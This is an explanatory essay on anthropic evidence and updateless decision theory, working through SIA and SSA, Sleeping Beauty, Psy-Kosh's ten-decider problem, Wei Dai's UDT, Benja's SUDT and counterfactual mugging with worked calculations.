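# Updatelessness and anthropic evidence: Psy-Kosh's problem, index numbers and the reference class

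## The question and the ideas it rests on

Anthropic reasoning deals with evidence that people have about themselves, such as that they exist, that they are one person rather than another, or that today is Monday. Updatelessness is a position in decision theory, the study of rational choice. Its defenders hold that people should do their part in the plan that was best by their initial probabilities, rather than revise their beliefs first and then choose an act. Both subjects bear on how someone should decide after making an observation that is more likely in one possible world than in another. The question is whether to give the first world more weight, even when the observation is only "I am the one who has to decide".

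A "world" here is a complete way things might be, though in the examples two worlds usually differ only in how a coin landed and what followed. Much of the debate arose from Psy-Kosh's problem, a puzzle from the discussion site LessWrong in which a coin toss determines how many members of a group have to make a choice.

### Updating on ordinary evidence

Suppose there are two urns. Urn A holds two red balls and eight black ones, and urn B holds six red and four black. Somebody secretly tosses a fair coin to pick an urn, then draws a ball at random from that urn. The ball is red. How confident should you be that it came from urn B?

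Bayesian updating answers this with three quantities, which Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, define in the usual way. The prior is the probability that you give to each hypothesis before you see the data: here 1/2 for each urn. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data you then see: 2/10 for a red ball from urn A, 6/10 for a red ball from urn B. The posterior is your probability afterwards, and it is proportional to the product of the other two:

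P(world | data) ∝ P(world) × P(data | world)

For urn A the product is 1/2 × 2/10 = 1/10, and for urn B it is 1/2 × 6/10 = 3/10. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 1/4 and 3/4. The calculation is quicker in odds. The urns start at 1:1, and a red ball is three times as likely from B as from A, so the odds move to 3:1 in favour of B. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so the rules below need to supply only that ratio.

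Nobody quarrels over the likelihoods in this example, because anyone who knows what is in the urns can read them off.

### Evidence about oneself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with the philosopher John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he lacked a belief that he could express only with the word "I". David Lewis took the point further by imagining two gods who know every fact about their world. They know that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and that the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is.

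Evidence about the position of that arrow is called self-locating evidence, or anthropic evidence. It includes evidence about which observer one is, as well as the mere fact that one exists or has been selected. Anthropic updating means changing one's credence (degree of belief) in whole worlds because of such evidence.

Some anthropic reasoning is uncontroversial. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (Bostrom 2002) describes a thought experiment called Dungeon, in which a hundred prisoners are each held in a separate cell. Ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, and most of the people Bostrom asked agreed. However, Dungeon involves only one world, so the prisoner has to work out their place within it but doesn't have to compare rival worlds.

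The likelihood of your evidence becomes hard to define when the possible worlds contain different numbers of people. For example, a machine creates one person if a fair coin lands heads and ten if it lands tails, each in a separate, identical room. You have just woken in such a room, and you know the set-up. The likelihood of your evidence on heads and on tails depends on how the evidence is described. If it is "somebody woke in a room like this one", it was certain either way. If it is "I woke in a room like this one", its likelihood depends on what would have counted as your not waking, which is not specified in the set-up.

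DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, identifies the controversial step in anthropic updating. If you know everything about a world, including which of its observers you are, the likelihood of your evidence is trivially 1 if that observer has the evidence and 0 if not. The controversial step is to go from there to the likelihood given the world alone, without specifying which observer you are. This requires saying how likely you were to exist in that world at all and, if you did exist there, how likely you were to be each of its observers. These questions don't arise with the urns, and the rules for anthropic updating differ in how they answer them.

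Standard Bayesian updating also faces a formal obstacle, because it suits hypotheses whose truth doesn't change while the evidence comes in. Once it has made you certain of something, it keeps you certain for good. But a professor who is rightly certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon should lose that certainty in the next half hour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that the standard rule needs to be amended or supplemented for beliefs of this sort, but they have many rival proposals for how to do it.

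### SIA and SSA

Let *n* be the number of observers in a world who have exactly your evidence, and *N* the total number of observers in that world. Each rule multiplies each world's prior probability by a factor calculated from these numbers, then rescales the results to add up to 1, as with the urns.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) favours a world in proportion to how many observers in it have your evidence. Its factor is *n*.

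Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as though you were randomly drawn from a set of observers called the reference class. SSA therefore favours a world in proportion to the share of its observers in that class who have your evidence. If the reference class is broad, meaning that it includes every observer, this share is *n*/*N*, where *n* is the number of observers in the world who have your evidence and *N* is the total number of observers in it.

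The narrowest possible reference class, called the minimal reference class, contains only the observers with exactly your evidence. The denominator is then also *n*, so the factor is *n*/*n* = 1 in any world where somebody has your evidence and 0 in any world where nobody does. SSA with a minimal reference class therefore rules out worlds that contain no observer with your evidence and otherwise leaves the prior unchanged. Which reference class is right is a separate dispute.

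In terms of DiGiovanni's two questions, someone who uses SSA takes their own existence for granted in any world that could have produced them. With the broad class, they suppose they were equally likely to be any observer in that world, while with the minimal class, they suppose they could only have been the one they are. Someone who uses SIA agrees with the broad-class reasoner that they were equally likely to be anybody, but also supposes they were more likely to exist in a world with more observers. This multiplies *n*/*N* by *N*, which gives *n*.

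This algebra also clears up a confusion over names. Bostrom used "SIA" for only the extra factor *N*, as an addition to SSA. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, uses it for SSA and the factor together, as most people now do and as the definition above does. In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom makes a further refinement by counting observer-moments, short stretches of an observer's life, instead of whole observers. One person who wakes twice with the same memories then counts as two.

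Suppose a machine creates one person if a fair coin lands heads and ten if it lands tails. Everybody wakes with the same evidence, so *n* and *N* are both 1 on heads and both 10 on tails. Under SIA the factors are 1 and 10, so the odds of heads to tails go from 1:1 to 1:10, and your credence in tails becomes 10/11. Under SSA the factors are 1/1 and 10/10 with the broad class, which here includes everyone the machine creates, and 1 and 1 with the minimal class, so both versions leave your credence in tails at 1/2.

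The two versions agree here, so we need other cases to tell them apart. Suppose the one person created on heads has a black beard, while on tails one of the ten has a black beard and the other nine have white ones. The rooms are dark at first, then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. This is a larger version of Bostrom's Incubator case, in which the machine makes either one man or two. Or suppose there are ten people whichever way the coin lands. On heads one of them gets a red jacket, on tails all ten do, and yours is red.

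| Your evidence | *n* and *N* on heads | *n* and *N* on tails | Credence in tails: SIA | SSA, broad class | SSA, minimal class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You woke; one person on heads, ten on tails | 1 and 1 | 10 and 10 | 10/11 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The same, and then you see that your beard is black | 1 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1/2 | 1/11 | 1/2 |
| Ten people either way; your jacket is red | 1 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10/11 | 10/11 | 1/2 |

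The black beard brings an SIA reasoner back down to even odds and moves a broad-class SSA reasoner from even odds a long way towards heads. The red jacket brings both to the same odds, because the worlds in that case contain equally many people and differ only in how many are in your position. An SSA reasoner who uses the minimal class never changes their odds, because each world contains at least one person who sees what you see.

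### Sleeping Beauty

Much of the literature uses one example. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and in between give her a drug that makes her forget the Monday waking. She knows all this beforehand, and she cannot tell one waking from another. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

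Adam Elga brought the problem to philosophers' attention in 2000 and answered 1/3. David Lewis replied in 2001 with 1/2. Their supporters are called thirders and halfers, respectively. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) describes the debate as still open. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) favored 1/3, while *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defended 1/2.

If one counts wakings as observers, this is the coin case again with two observers instead of ten. In Armstrong's calculations, the three possible wakings (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails) each get probability 1/3 under SIA, so heads gets 1/3. Under SSA, heads and tails each get 1/2, and the 1/2 for tails is split equally between its two wakings, so each gets 1/4.

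The answers differ again if somebody then tells Beauty that it is Monday. A thirder rules out Tuesday and arrives at 1/2 for heads. A halfer who uses the broad class also rules out Tuesday, which leaves 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, and these rescale to 2/3 for heads. A halfer who uses the minimal class says 1/2 both before and after the news.

### From credences to choices

Deciding what to do requires a theory of choice as well as a credence, and here too there are rival theories. According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out, including what the act shows about the choices of similar agents.

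The difference matters whenever several people reason alike. Suppose each person the machine creates can press a button or leave it alone. On tails there are ten people, with the same information and habits of thought, so if one presses, they all do. Decisions that match for this reason are called linked decisions. As Armstrong explains, a follower of CDT ignores the other nine presses because pressing one's own button does not cause them, whereas a follower of EDT counts all ten.

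In their usual form, both theories evaluate one act at a time, using the agent's credences at that moment. The alternative is to evaluate a plan, or policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation in which one might have to decide. Evaluating a plan ex ante means using the probabilities one held before the evidence arrived. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) contrasts this with *de se* approaches, in which an agent forms beliefs about where it is in the scenario and evaluates the action it now faces. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a study of games whose players forget things, makes the same distinction. A player can calculate the gains from the present moment onwards, or the effect on the value of the whole game as it stood before play began. Updateless decision theory is the proposal that an agent should always follow the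 plan that is best ex ante.

With ordinary evidence, it makes no difference which of these you do. We can add a bet to the urn example that wins $10 if the ball came from urn B and loses $20 if it came from urn A. You may look at the ball before you choose. If it is red, your credence in B is 3/4, so the bet has an expected value of 3/4 × $10 − 1/4 × $20 = $2.50 and you take it. If it is black, your credence in B is 1/3, so the bet has an expected value of −$10 and you refuse.

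Before the ball is drawn, you have four possible plans. Always betting is worth 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5, and never betting is worth $0. The chance of drawing a red ball from urn B is 3/10 and from urn A 1/10, so betting only if the ball is red is worth 3/10 × $10 − 1/10 × $20 = $1. Betting only if it is black is worth 2/10 × $10 − 4/10 × $20 = −$6. The best plan is to bet on red and refuse on black, which is also what you did by updating.

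The results match because a plan's value is a sum with one term for each thing you might see. The $1 is the $2.50 multiplied by the 4/10 chance of seeing a red ball, and the −$6 is the −$10 multiplied by the 6/10 chance of seeing a black one. So whoever makes the best choice after each observation has also followed the best plan. But this relies on each world having one person who draws one ball and makes one bet. It may not hold when the coin also determines how many people see a red ball and must decide what to do.

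## Psy-Kosh's problem and the green-room bet

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, described a bet in which updating on your own situation and following the best plan lead to opposite choices. He called it an updateless dilemma.

The bet depends on a "logical coin", a mathematical fact that nobody involved has worked out. Yudkowsky used the 256th binary digit of pi, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If you have never calculated the digit, you can reasonably give each answer a credence of 1/2. He specified that the coin was not a quantum one. On the many-worlds interpretation, a quantum coin lands both ways, in different branches of reality, so both groups of people in the story would exist, whereas a digit of pi has only one value.

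An experimenter puts you to sleep and makes twenty copies of you. If a coin lands heads, 18 of them wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it lands tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. You wake and see that your room is green. The experimenter then offers everyone in a green room a bet. If they all accept, each copy in a green room gets $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. Otherwise no money changes hands. You care about all the copies equally, so only the total matters to you. Yudkowsky also supposed that you choose as if your answer determined the answers of all copies who reason as you do.

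If everyone asked says yes, the total on heads is 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12. On tails it is 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52.

A copy has an 18/20 chance of a green room on heads and a 2/20 chance on tails. Your green room therefore moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, and your credence in heads becomes 9/10. SIA and broad-class SSA agree on this figure, as they did about the red jackets. The expected value of a joint yes is then

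9/10 × $12 − 1/10 × $52 = $5.60

and you accept. Before you went to sleep, however, the plan "say yes if the room is green" was worth

1/2 × $12 − 1/2 × $52 = −$20

so you would have wanted every copy to refuse. You learned nothing in between that you had not foreseen. You knew that some copies would wake in green rooms whichever way the coin landed, and that each of them would arrive at $5.60.

This conflict between earlier and later choices is called dynamic inconsistency. Yudkowsky took it as evidence against the update. A decision system that could rewrite itself would do so before the experiment, so that its later copies would not update on the colour of their rooms.

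### The paperclip version

Yudkowsky at first suspected that the $5.60 counted the same people twice. On heads there are more copies in green rooms to collect a dollar, and you are also more likely to be one of them. To check, he replaced the money with paperclips and the person with an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist and doesn't care what happens to itself or its copies.

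The rooms are as before. If everyone in a green room says yes, the experimenter makes one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. If their answers differ, the experimenter destroys five. An agent that wakes in a green room and updates to 9/10 calculates

9/10 × 1 − 1/10 × 3 = +0.6 paperclips

while the same plan, judged beforehand, is worth

1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 3 = −1 paperclip.

The reversal remains even though the stakes no longer depend on how many copies are in green rooms and nobody gains or loses anything personally, so care for one's copies can't be the cause. The copies do still share a goal, since they all want the same paperclips to exist. The agent may also still be double counting in another way, if the number of copies raises its credence in heads and is then counted again in the effects of their linked answers. Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy might claim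 only a fraction of the responsibility for the joint result, but Yudkowsky disliked the idea.

He first concluded that one might abandon anthropic reasoning altogether. It relied on notions he considered poorly defined, such as consciousness, identity and the reference class, so it seemed that little would be lost. But without it, he saw no good way to deny that he was a Boltzmann brain, a brain formed briefly by chance movements of matter, complete with false memories. He found the argument from consistency compelling but this consequence very hard to accept, and he left the conflict unresolved.

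### Psy-Kosh's marbles

In a comment on the dilemma, the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh asked why it was anthropic at all, and offered a version without copying. Twenty rational people meet and discuss what they will do. There are two buckets of marbles, one with 18 green and 2 red, the other with 2 green and 18 red. A logical coin has already determined which bucket they will use. Each person takes a marble from it without looking and keeps it. Everyone with a green marble then faces Yudkowsky's offer, with the same payoffs and the same requirement that they all say yes.

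Yudkowsky at first objected that there would be no paradox if the experimenter asked one person chosen at random. Psy-Kosh explained that everybody draws, and that everybody with a green marble has to answer. Yudkowsky then agreed that the two problems looked equivalent, and that someone who draws a green marble should be 90% confident that the bucket is the mostly green one.

That second concession made it much harder to blame anthropic reasoning. In the green-room story, one can doubt whether "you" had any definite chance of waking in a green room, because the copies didn't exist until the experimenter made them. But the twenty people with marbles exist whichever bucket they use. Each person's chance of drawing green is 18/20 or 2/20, depending on the bucket, and can be worked out from its contents, as with the red and black balls in the urns. Psy-Kosh concluded that if the conflict was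 a reason to stop updating on anthropic evidence, it was equally a reason to stop updating on ordinary evidence, at least where the uncertainty is about a logical fact.

The LessWrong user Ape in the coat took up this point in *Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory* (2023) and added a private bet that supports the 90%. Everyone, whatever colour they see, guesses how the coin landed, and personally wins $10 if right or loses $10 if wrong. Someone who sees green and guesses heads has an expected gain of 9/10 × $10 − 1/10 × $10 = $8. The plan "guess heads on green and tails on red" is also worth $8 before anyone draws, because it makes 18 of the 20 people right whichever way the coin landed, so updating and planning lead to the same guesses in this bet.

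### The ten-person version

In *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, the LessWrong user cousin_it restated the comment "in simpler terms", with different numbers and a different story. This version is now known as Psy-Kosh's problem. Ten people want to help children in Africa. An organizer puts them in separate rooms and tosses a coin. On heads, the organizer picks one of them at random to be a "decider". On tails, nine become deciders. (In the green-room bet, heads was the result that involved more people.) The organizer tells each person whether they are a decider but says nothing about the others, then asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay".

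If the sole decider says yea on heads, the organizer gives $100 to a charity. If all nine say yea on tails, the charity gets $1,000. If every decider says nay, it gets $700 however the coin landed. If the deciders disagree, it gets nothing.

The rule for disagreement is harsher than in the marble version, where a single refusal only cancels the bet. Here, one dissenter among nine deciders costs the charity at least $700. The rule also makes randomizing a poor strategy. If each decider tossed a private coin to choose between yea and nay, nine deciders would agree only 2 times in 512, and the expected donation would fall to about $202. If all deciders use the same odds, no other mix of the two answers does better than a certain nay, so the group only has to compare two plans, always yea and always nay.

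Beforehand, yea is worth 1/2 × $1,000 + 1/2 × $100 = $550, and nay is worth $700 for certain. The ten people should therefore agree to say nay.

Now suppose you are in your room and the organizer tells you that you are a decider. The chance of this was 9/10 on tails and 1/10 on heads, so your credence in tails rises from 1/2 to 9/10. If you assume all the deciders will answer alike, yea is worth 9/10 × $1,000 + 1/10 × $100 = $910. Nay is still worth $700, so yea now looks better by $210, and every other decider can make the same calculation.

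The table lists the four situations in which you could find yourself, with the probability of each before the coin toss.

| Coin | Your position | Probability | Donation if the deciders say yea | Donation if they say nay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Decider | 9/20 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Tails | Not a decider | 1/20 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Heads | Decider | 1/20 | $100 | $700 |
| Heads | Not a decider | 9/20 | $100 | $700 |

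The $550 is an average over all four rows, while the $910 is an average over the two in which you are a decider. In the other two, yea is worth 1/10 × $1,000 + 9/10 × $100 = $190. You have an even chance of being a decider, so the overall average is half of $910 plus half of $190, which is $550.

In the urn example, the best choice after each observation was also part of the best plan, because a bet you made on seeing red had no effect when you saw black. But the plan to say yea has effects even when you are not a decider, because other people are then carrying it out. The calculation that gives $910 leaves out these effects, which are mostly bad because someone who has not been picked is probably in the heads world, where yea brings in only $100.

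Over a hundred rounds of the game, with 50 heads and 50 tails, the charity receives 50 × $1,000 + 50 × $100 = $55,000 if the deciders always say yea and $70,000 if they always say nay. The organizer tells somebody "you are a decider" 500 times in those rounds, 450 of them after tails and 50 after heads. A decider who is 90% confident of tails is therefore perfectly calibrated, but the charity receives $15,000 less if the deciders act on that confidence by saying yea.

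A reader who replied to cousin_it explained how this can happen. Once the organizer has told everyone whether they are a decider, nine of the ten people will guess the coin correctly and one will guess wrongly. On tails, the person who guesses wrongly is the one left out of the decision, but on heads it is the sole decider, so the person misled by the evidence makes the choice alone.

Another reader objected to the name "non-anthropic". The reader argued that such problems are hard because you must reason about other deciders whose choices will match yours, not because of consciousness or copying, and that the ten-person version keeps all of this difficulty. Being picked is also evidence about yourself, which makes the problem anthropic in a broad sense. But the organizer picks people by an ordinary chance process with known odds, so you can see the conflict without settling how likely you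 were to exist or which of several copies is "you".

### What the reversal depends on

The reversal requires shared goals, linked answers and updating. It disappears if any one of these is missing.

People have shared goals when they all rank the outcomes the same way and care about them whether or not they are deciders. Suppose instead that there is no charity, the organizer pays the full sum to each decider personally, and all ten people are selfish. Only the two decider rows of the table now matter to you. Before you learn your role, yea is worth 9/20 × $1,000 + 1/20 × $100 = $455, and nay is worth 1/2 × $700 = $350. After you learn that you are a decider, the figures double to $910 and $700. Yea is the better choice both times, so there is no reversal. A reversal requires a goal that people still have when somebody else is deciding, though the goal doesn't have to be altruistic, as the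 paperclips example showed.

The $910 calculation compares a world where all the deciders say yea with one where they all say nay, so it requires their answers to be linked. One decider can make that comparison only by treating their own answer as settling the others. Copies of a single person may well answer alike. If the deciders are different people, the link needs another basis, such as equal information and a common method of reasoning. Several of the readers who answered cousin_it doubted that a decider could assume such a link.

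Radford Neal, in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers*, worked out what happens to the marble version without the link. Suppose you hold a green marble and think that each of the others with a green marble will say yes with probability *p*, independently of you and of one another. The bet goes ahead only if they all say yes. There are 17 of them if the bucket is mostly green and 1 if it is mostly red, so the expected value of your yes is

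9/10 × $12 × *p*¹⁷ − 1/10 × $52 × *p*

If everyone has agreed to refuse and you expect them to keep to it, *p* is 0 and so is the value of saying yes. You gain nothing by breaking the agreement, even though you are 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. If you think the others might waver a little, saying yes is worse than refusing, and it stays worse until *p* reaches about 0.955. Neal argues that the original calculation goes wrong by treating all the people with green marbles as one person making one decision.

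The same test gives an even clearer answer in the ten-person version. If you expect any other deciders to say nay, your yea is worth 1/10 × $100 = $10, because on tails your answers would differ and the charity would get nothing. Your nay is worth $700.

However, removing the link does not by itself lead the group to the better plan. If you are sure that the others will say yea, your yea is worth $910 and your nay only $70. A reader of Ape in the coat's post similarly pointed out that "always yes" and "always no" are both stable in the marble problem, meaning that nobody does better by departing from either on their own. Removing the link does eliminate the conflict between earlier and later judgments. Neal calculated that someone who is certain that the others will say yes should plan to say yes even before drawing a marble, because that plan has an expected loss of $20 rather than $22.80.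 With the others' answers held fixed, your plan affects the outcome only when you have a green marble, so the guarantee from the urn example applies again.

The conflict depends on updating, because the two sums differ only in the weights they give to the worlds. If a decider keeps the probability of tails at 1/2, yea is worth $550 and nay $700 both before and after the organizer speaks. An SSA reasoner with the minimal reference class keeps it at 1/2 automatically. But keeping it there seems to require ignoring evidence that was nine times as likely on tails. One could also accept a credence of 9/10 in tails but deny that it should be multiplied by the payoffs of a joint decision.

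Cousin_it asked readers which answer was right. Anyone who said that updateless decision theory or reflective consistency requires a nay also had to find the mistake in the calculation that leads to $910.

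## The updateless answer: fix the weights and choose a plan

Defenders of updateless decision theory (UDT) answer cousin_it's question with "nay". They think the $910 calculation is wrong because it leaves out the cases in which you are not a decider. They keep each world's weight at its original probability and use the evidence only to find out which part of the plan to carry out.

### Choosing the output of an algorithm

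The cryptographer Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai recalled in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that anthropic reasoning originally prompted this line of thought, and Sleeping Beauty comes first in Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012).

Dai describes choice from the position of a computer program, the agent's decision algorithm S. S receives an input X, containing everything the agent remembers and perceives, and must return an output Y, the agent's choice. Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other output Z.

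An agent's choice can have consequences beyond the place where the agent is. Dai represents each possible world as a program that may run S at one or more points. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that runs S on X gets Y every time. Any other algorithm that always matches S also returns Y on X, just as two working calculators must show the same product for 17 × 23 even though neither affects the other.

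The agent has preferences about how all these programs run. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an output as

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is one complete history of all the programs, U(E) is how much the agent values that history, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if S returned Y on input X. The sum covers every possible history, and the agent returns the output with the highest total. Dai left the workings of M open, because nobody had a general method for assigning probabilities to mathematical facts that one hasn't worked out. (Dai later had the agent choose a whole plan at once instead of one output at a time, and named this repaired version UDT1.1.)

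If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, U is a sum of separate utilities for each world, each multiplied by a fixed weight. When X arrives, the agent can ignore any world that never runs S on X and doesn't otherwise depend on S's output for X, because its choice makes no difference there. But unlike a Bayesian, it never sets a world's probability to zero and scales up the rest. This difference matters when nobody in a world receives X, but what happens there still depends on what S would have returned.

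### Learning without updating

Dai gave an example in which the theory reproduces ordinary learning, in reply to the concern that an agent that never updates cannot learn. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Somebody draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so confident mistakes lower its score sharply. It wants the highest average score over all possible orders of the balls.

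There are 10! = 3,628,800 orders, all with the same weight. The agent needs a plan that states a probability for every possible history of draws. Consider the line of the plan for the history "red, red". It comes into use in 806,400 of the orders. The third ball is red in 302,400 of these and white in the other 504,000. If the plan gives red a probability of *p* at this point, the line contributes

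(302,400 × log *p* + 504,000 × log(1 − *p*)) / 3,628,800

to the average score. The best value of *p* is 302,400/806,400 = 3/8, which is also the proportion of red balls among the eight left in the urn.

A Bayesian would discard the 2,822,400 orders that don't begin with two reds, divide by 806,400 instead of 3,628,800, and also get 3/8. The divisor doesn't change which *p* is best. The two methods agree because the line for "red, red" has no effect in orders that begin any other way, but this isn't true of the deciders' line in Psy-Kosh's problem.

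### The ten deciders in a formal model

Dai's theory is more elaborate than these puzzles require, so the LessWrong user Benja offered a simpler version in *SUDT* (2014), short for "Simple Updateless Decision Theory". This version has six components, which the table applies to the ten-person version of Psy-Kosh's problem.

| Component | What it is | In the ten-person problem |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | The ways chance could turn out | Twenty: heads with each person as the sole decider, and tails with each person as the one left out |
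| Prior weights | The probability of each world before anyone learns anything | 1/20 each |
| Situations | The states of information in which somebody has to choose | Ten, such as "I am person 4 and I am a decider" |
| Plan | One action for each situation | A list of ten answers, each yea or nay |
| Outcome function | What happens in each world if people follow a given plan | The donation |
| Utility function | The value of each outcome | The number of dollars |

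The value of a plan π is then

V(π) = Σ P(*w*) × U(*o*(*w*, π))

where P(*w*) is the prior weight of world *w* and *o*(*w*, π) is the outcome of following the plan in that world. The rule is to choose the plan with the highest value.

Since the ten people know who they are, the plan can assign them different answers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such plans, but the people are interchangeable, so only the number of yeas in a plan matters.

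| Number of people whose line is "yea" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected donation | $700 | $355 | $290 | $200 | $110 | $130 | $550 |

In the best plan, all ten people answer "nay". This result doesn't assume that all the deciders answer alike, because the comparison includes every plan in which their answers differ.

Suppose you are person 4 and the organizer tells you that you are a decider. You find the plan's line for that situation and answer "nay", as it specifies. You use the observation only to find that line. The worlds keep their weights of 1/20, and the formula for V(π) contains no term for the situation you find yourself in.

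The theory still takes account of the evidence, as a side bet shows. Suppose the organizer also offers each decider a separate bet on the charity's behalf, which adds $10 to the donation on tails and subtracts $50 on heads. With a 50% chance of tails, one such bet would lose $20 on average. But if every decider accepts, the charity wins nine bets on tails and loses one on heads, so the plan is worth 1/2 × 9 × $10 − 1/2 × $50 = +$20. A UDT decider therefore accepts, just as someone who was 90% confident of tails would. The greater number of deciders on tails affects the outcomes by multiplying the winnings from the side bet, but it doesn't multiply the main donation, which is $1,000 in total when nine people say yea.

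### A million people and a biased coin

Benja made the conflict starker by changing the numbers. Omega, a stock character in these puzzles who is honest and very good at predicting people, puts a million people in separate rooms. They all want the same outcome and know the theory. Omega tosses a coin with a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. On heads, it asks everyone to choose between "H" and "T". On tails, it asks only one person, picked at random. If the coin lands heads and everyone chooses H, or it lands tails and the one person chooses T, Omega creates an AI that is good for humanity. Otherwise it wipes humanity out.

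Omega asks you, which was certain to happen on heads but had only a one-in-a-million chance on tails. The odds of heads to tails therefore move from 1:999 to 1,000,000:999, or about 1,000 to 1, and your credence in heads rises to about 99.9%. If you assume that everyone asked will give the same answer, H now seems to give humanity a 99.9% chance of survival.

If everyone's line says H, humanity survives only on heads, which has a probability of 1/1000. If everyone's line says T, it survives on tails, with a probability of 999/1000. If *k* of the million lines say T, and *k* is at least 1, heads always leads to disaster, and humanity's chance of survival is 999/1000 × *k*/1,000,000. This is highest when *k* is a million, so everyone should choose T.

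As with the ten deciders, if Omega repeated this many times, nearly everyone it questioned would be right about the coin, but acting on that belief would nearly always end in disaster.

### Counterfactual mugging

Benja called this problem "probably counterfactual mugging", after a puzzle in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In Dai's version, Omega tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 on heads. On tails, Omega gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Nesov stipulated that you hear about the arrangement only after the toss, when Omega asks you to pay, and that you will never meet Omega again.

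Suppose you start with $100. If your plan is to pay, you end up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If your plan is to refuse, you have $100 either way. Paying is therefore better by $4,950 on average. With these sums, it remains the better plan as long as Omega predicts correctly more than 50.5% of the time.

Someone who updates on the coin landing heads gives tails a credence of zero and sees only the loss of $100. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) explains that followers of both CDT and EDT normally refuse to pay at this point, although they would have seen the value of committing to pay if they'd had the chance early enough.

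Omega's request for $100 rules out tails altogether, but in the million-person problem, hearing the question rules out only the tails worlds in which Omega asks somebody else. Those are nearly all the tails worlds, so tails becomes very improbable.

To compare the problems directly, Benja wrote versions of the mugging and Yudkowsky's green-room story that both use the 1/1000 coin and put the fate of humanity at stake. In this mugging, if the coin lands heads, Omega asks you to choose H or T. If it lands tails, Omega instead acts on its prediction of what you would have said. In the green-room story, Omega makes a million copies of you. It puts them all in green rooms on heads but only one in a green room on tails, and it questions only the copies in green rooms.

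| Problem | Your chance of facing the question on heads | Your chance on tails | Credence in heads after updating | Chance of survival if the plan is H | Chance of survival if the plan is T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/1000 | 999/1000 |
| A million people | 1 | 1/1,000,000 | about 0.999 | 1/1000 | 999/1000 |
| A million copies | 1 | 1/1,000,000 | about 0.999 | 1/1000 | 999/1000 |

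The credence for the copies is the one SIA and broad-class SSA give. In SUDT, the mugging and the copying story are the same problem because each has two worlds, one situation and the same table of outcomes.

One can choose T in the million-person problem but refuse to pay Omega in the mugging. An SSA reasoner with the minimal reference class keeps the odds at 1:999 in the first case, because somebody hears the question whichever way the coin lands. In the mugging, nobody hears it if the coin lands tails, so the same reasoner rules out tails. Updatelessness goes further by letting a world keep its weight even if it contains nobody with your evidence.

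In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), the LessWrong user AlephNeil treats Omega's prediction as though it were another instance of the player, with the same information. The player then faces the question however the coin lands, which is why your answer on heads matters even if the coin landed tails. If Omega predicts by simulating you, this is close to literally true, and you might pay even after updating, because you could be the simulated person whose answer decides whether the real person gets $10,000. At even odds, and if you care about the real person's money, paying is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950. Under UDT, you should still pay if Omega instead predicts your answer from what it knows of your character, without simulating anyone.

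A symmetrical variant supports paying even though the payer never loses money overall. Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and afterwards gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 every time, while someone who considers only the effects of paying in the world they are in refuses and gains nothing.

### The deciders whom nobody picked

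Benja argues that your answer matters even in a world where nobody asks you for it, such as the one in the million-person problem where the coin landed tails and Omega picked somebody else. The argument uses the idea of an "l-zombie", or logical zombie, a person who could have existed but doesn't. An l-zombie's reasoning is mathematically well defined, just as a digit of pi has a value before anyone calculates it, but nobody ever goes through that reasoning, so nobody experiences it.

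The version of you that hears Omega's question is an l-zombie in most of the tails worlds. It would reason that the coin probably landed heads because Omega has asked it, and it would be wrong. Such errors are usually harmless, because nothing in the real world depends on what an l-zombie would conclude, so people who do exist can still draw conclusions from their existence.

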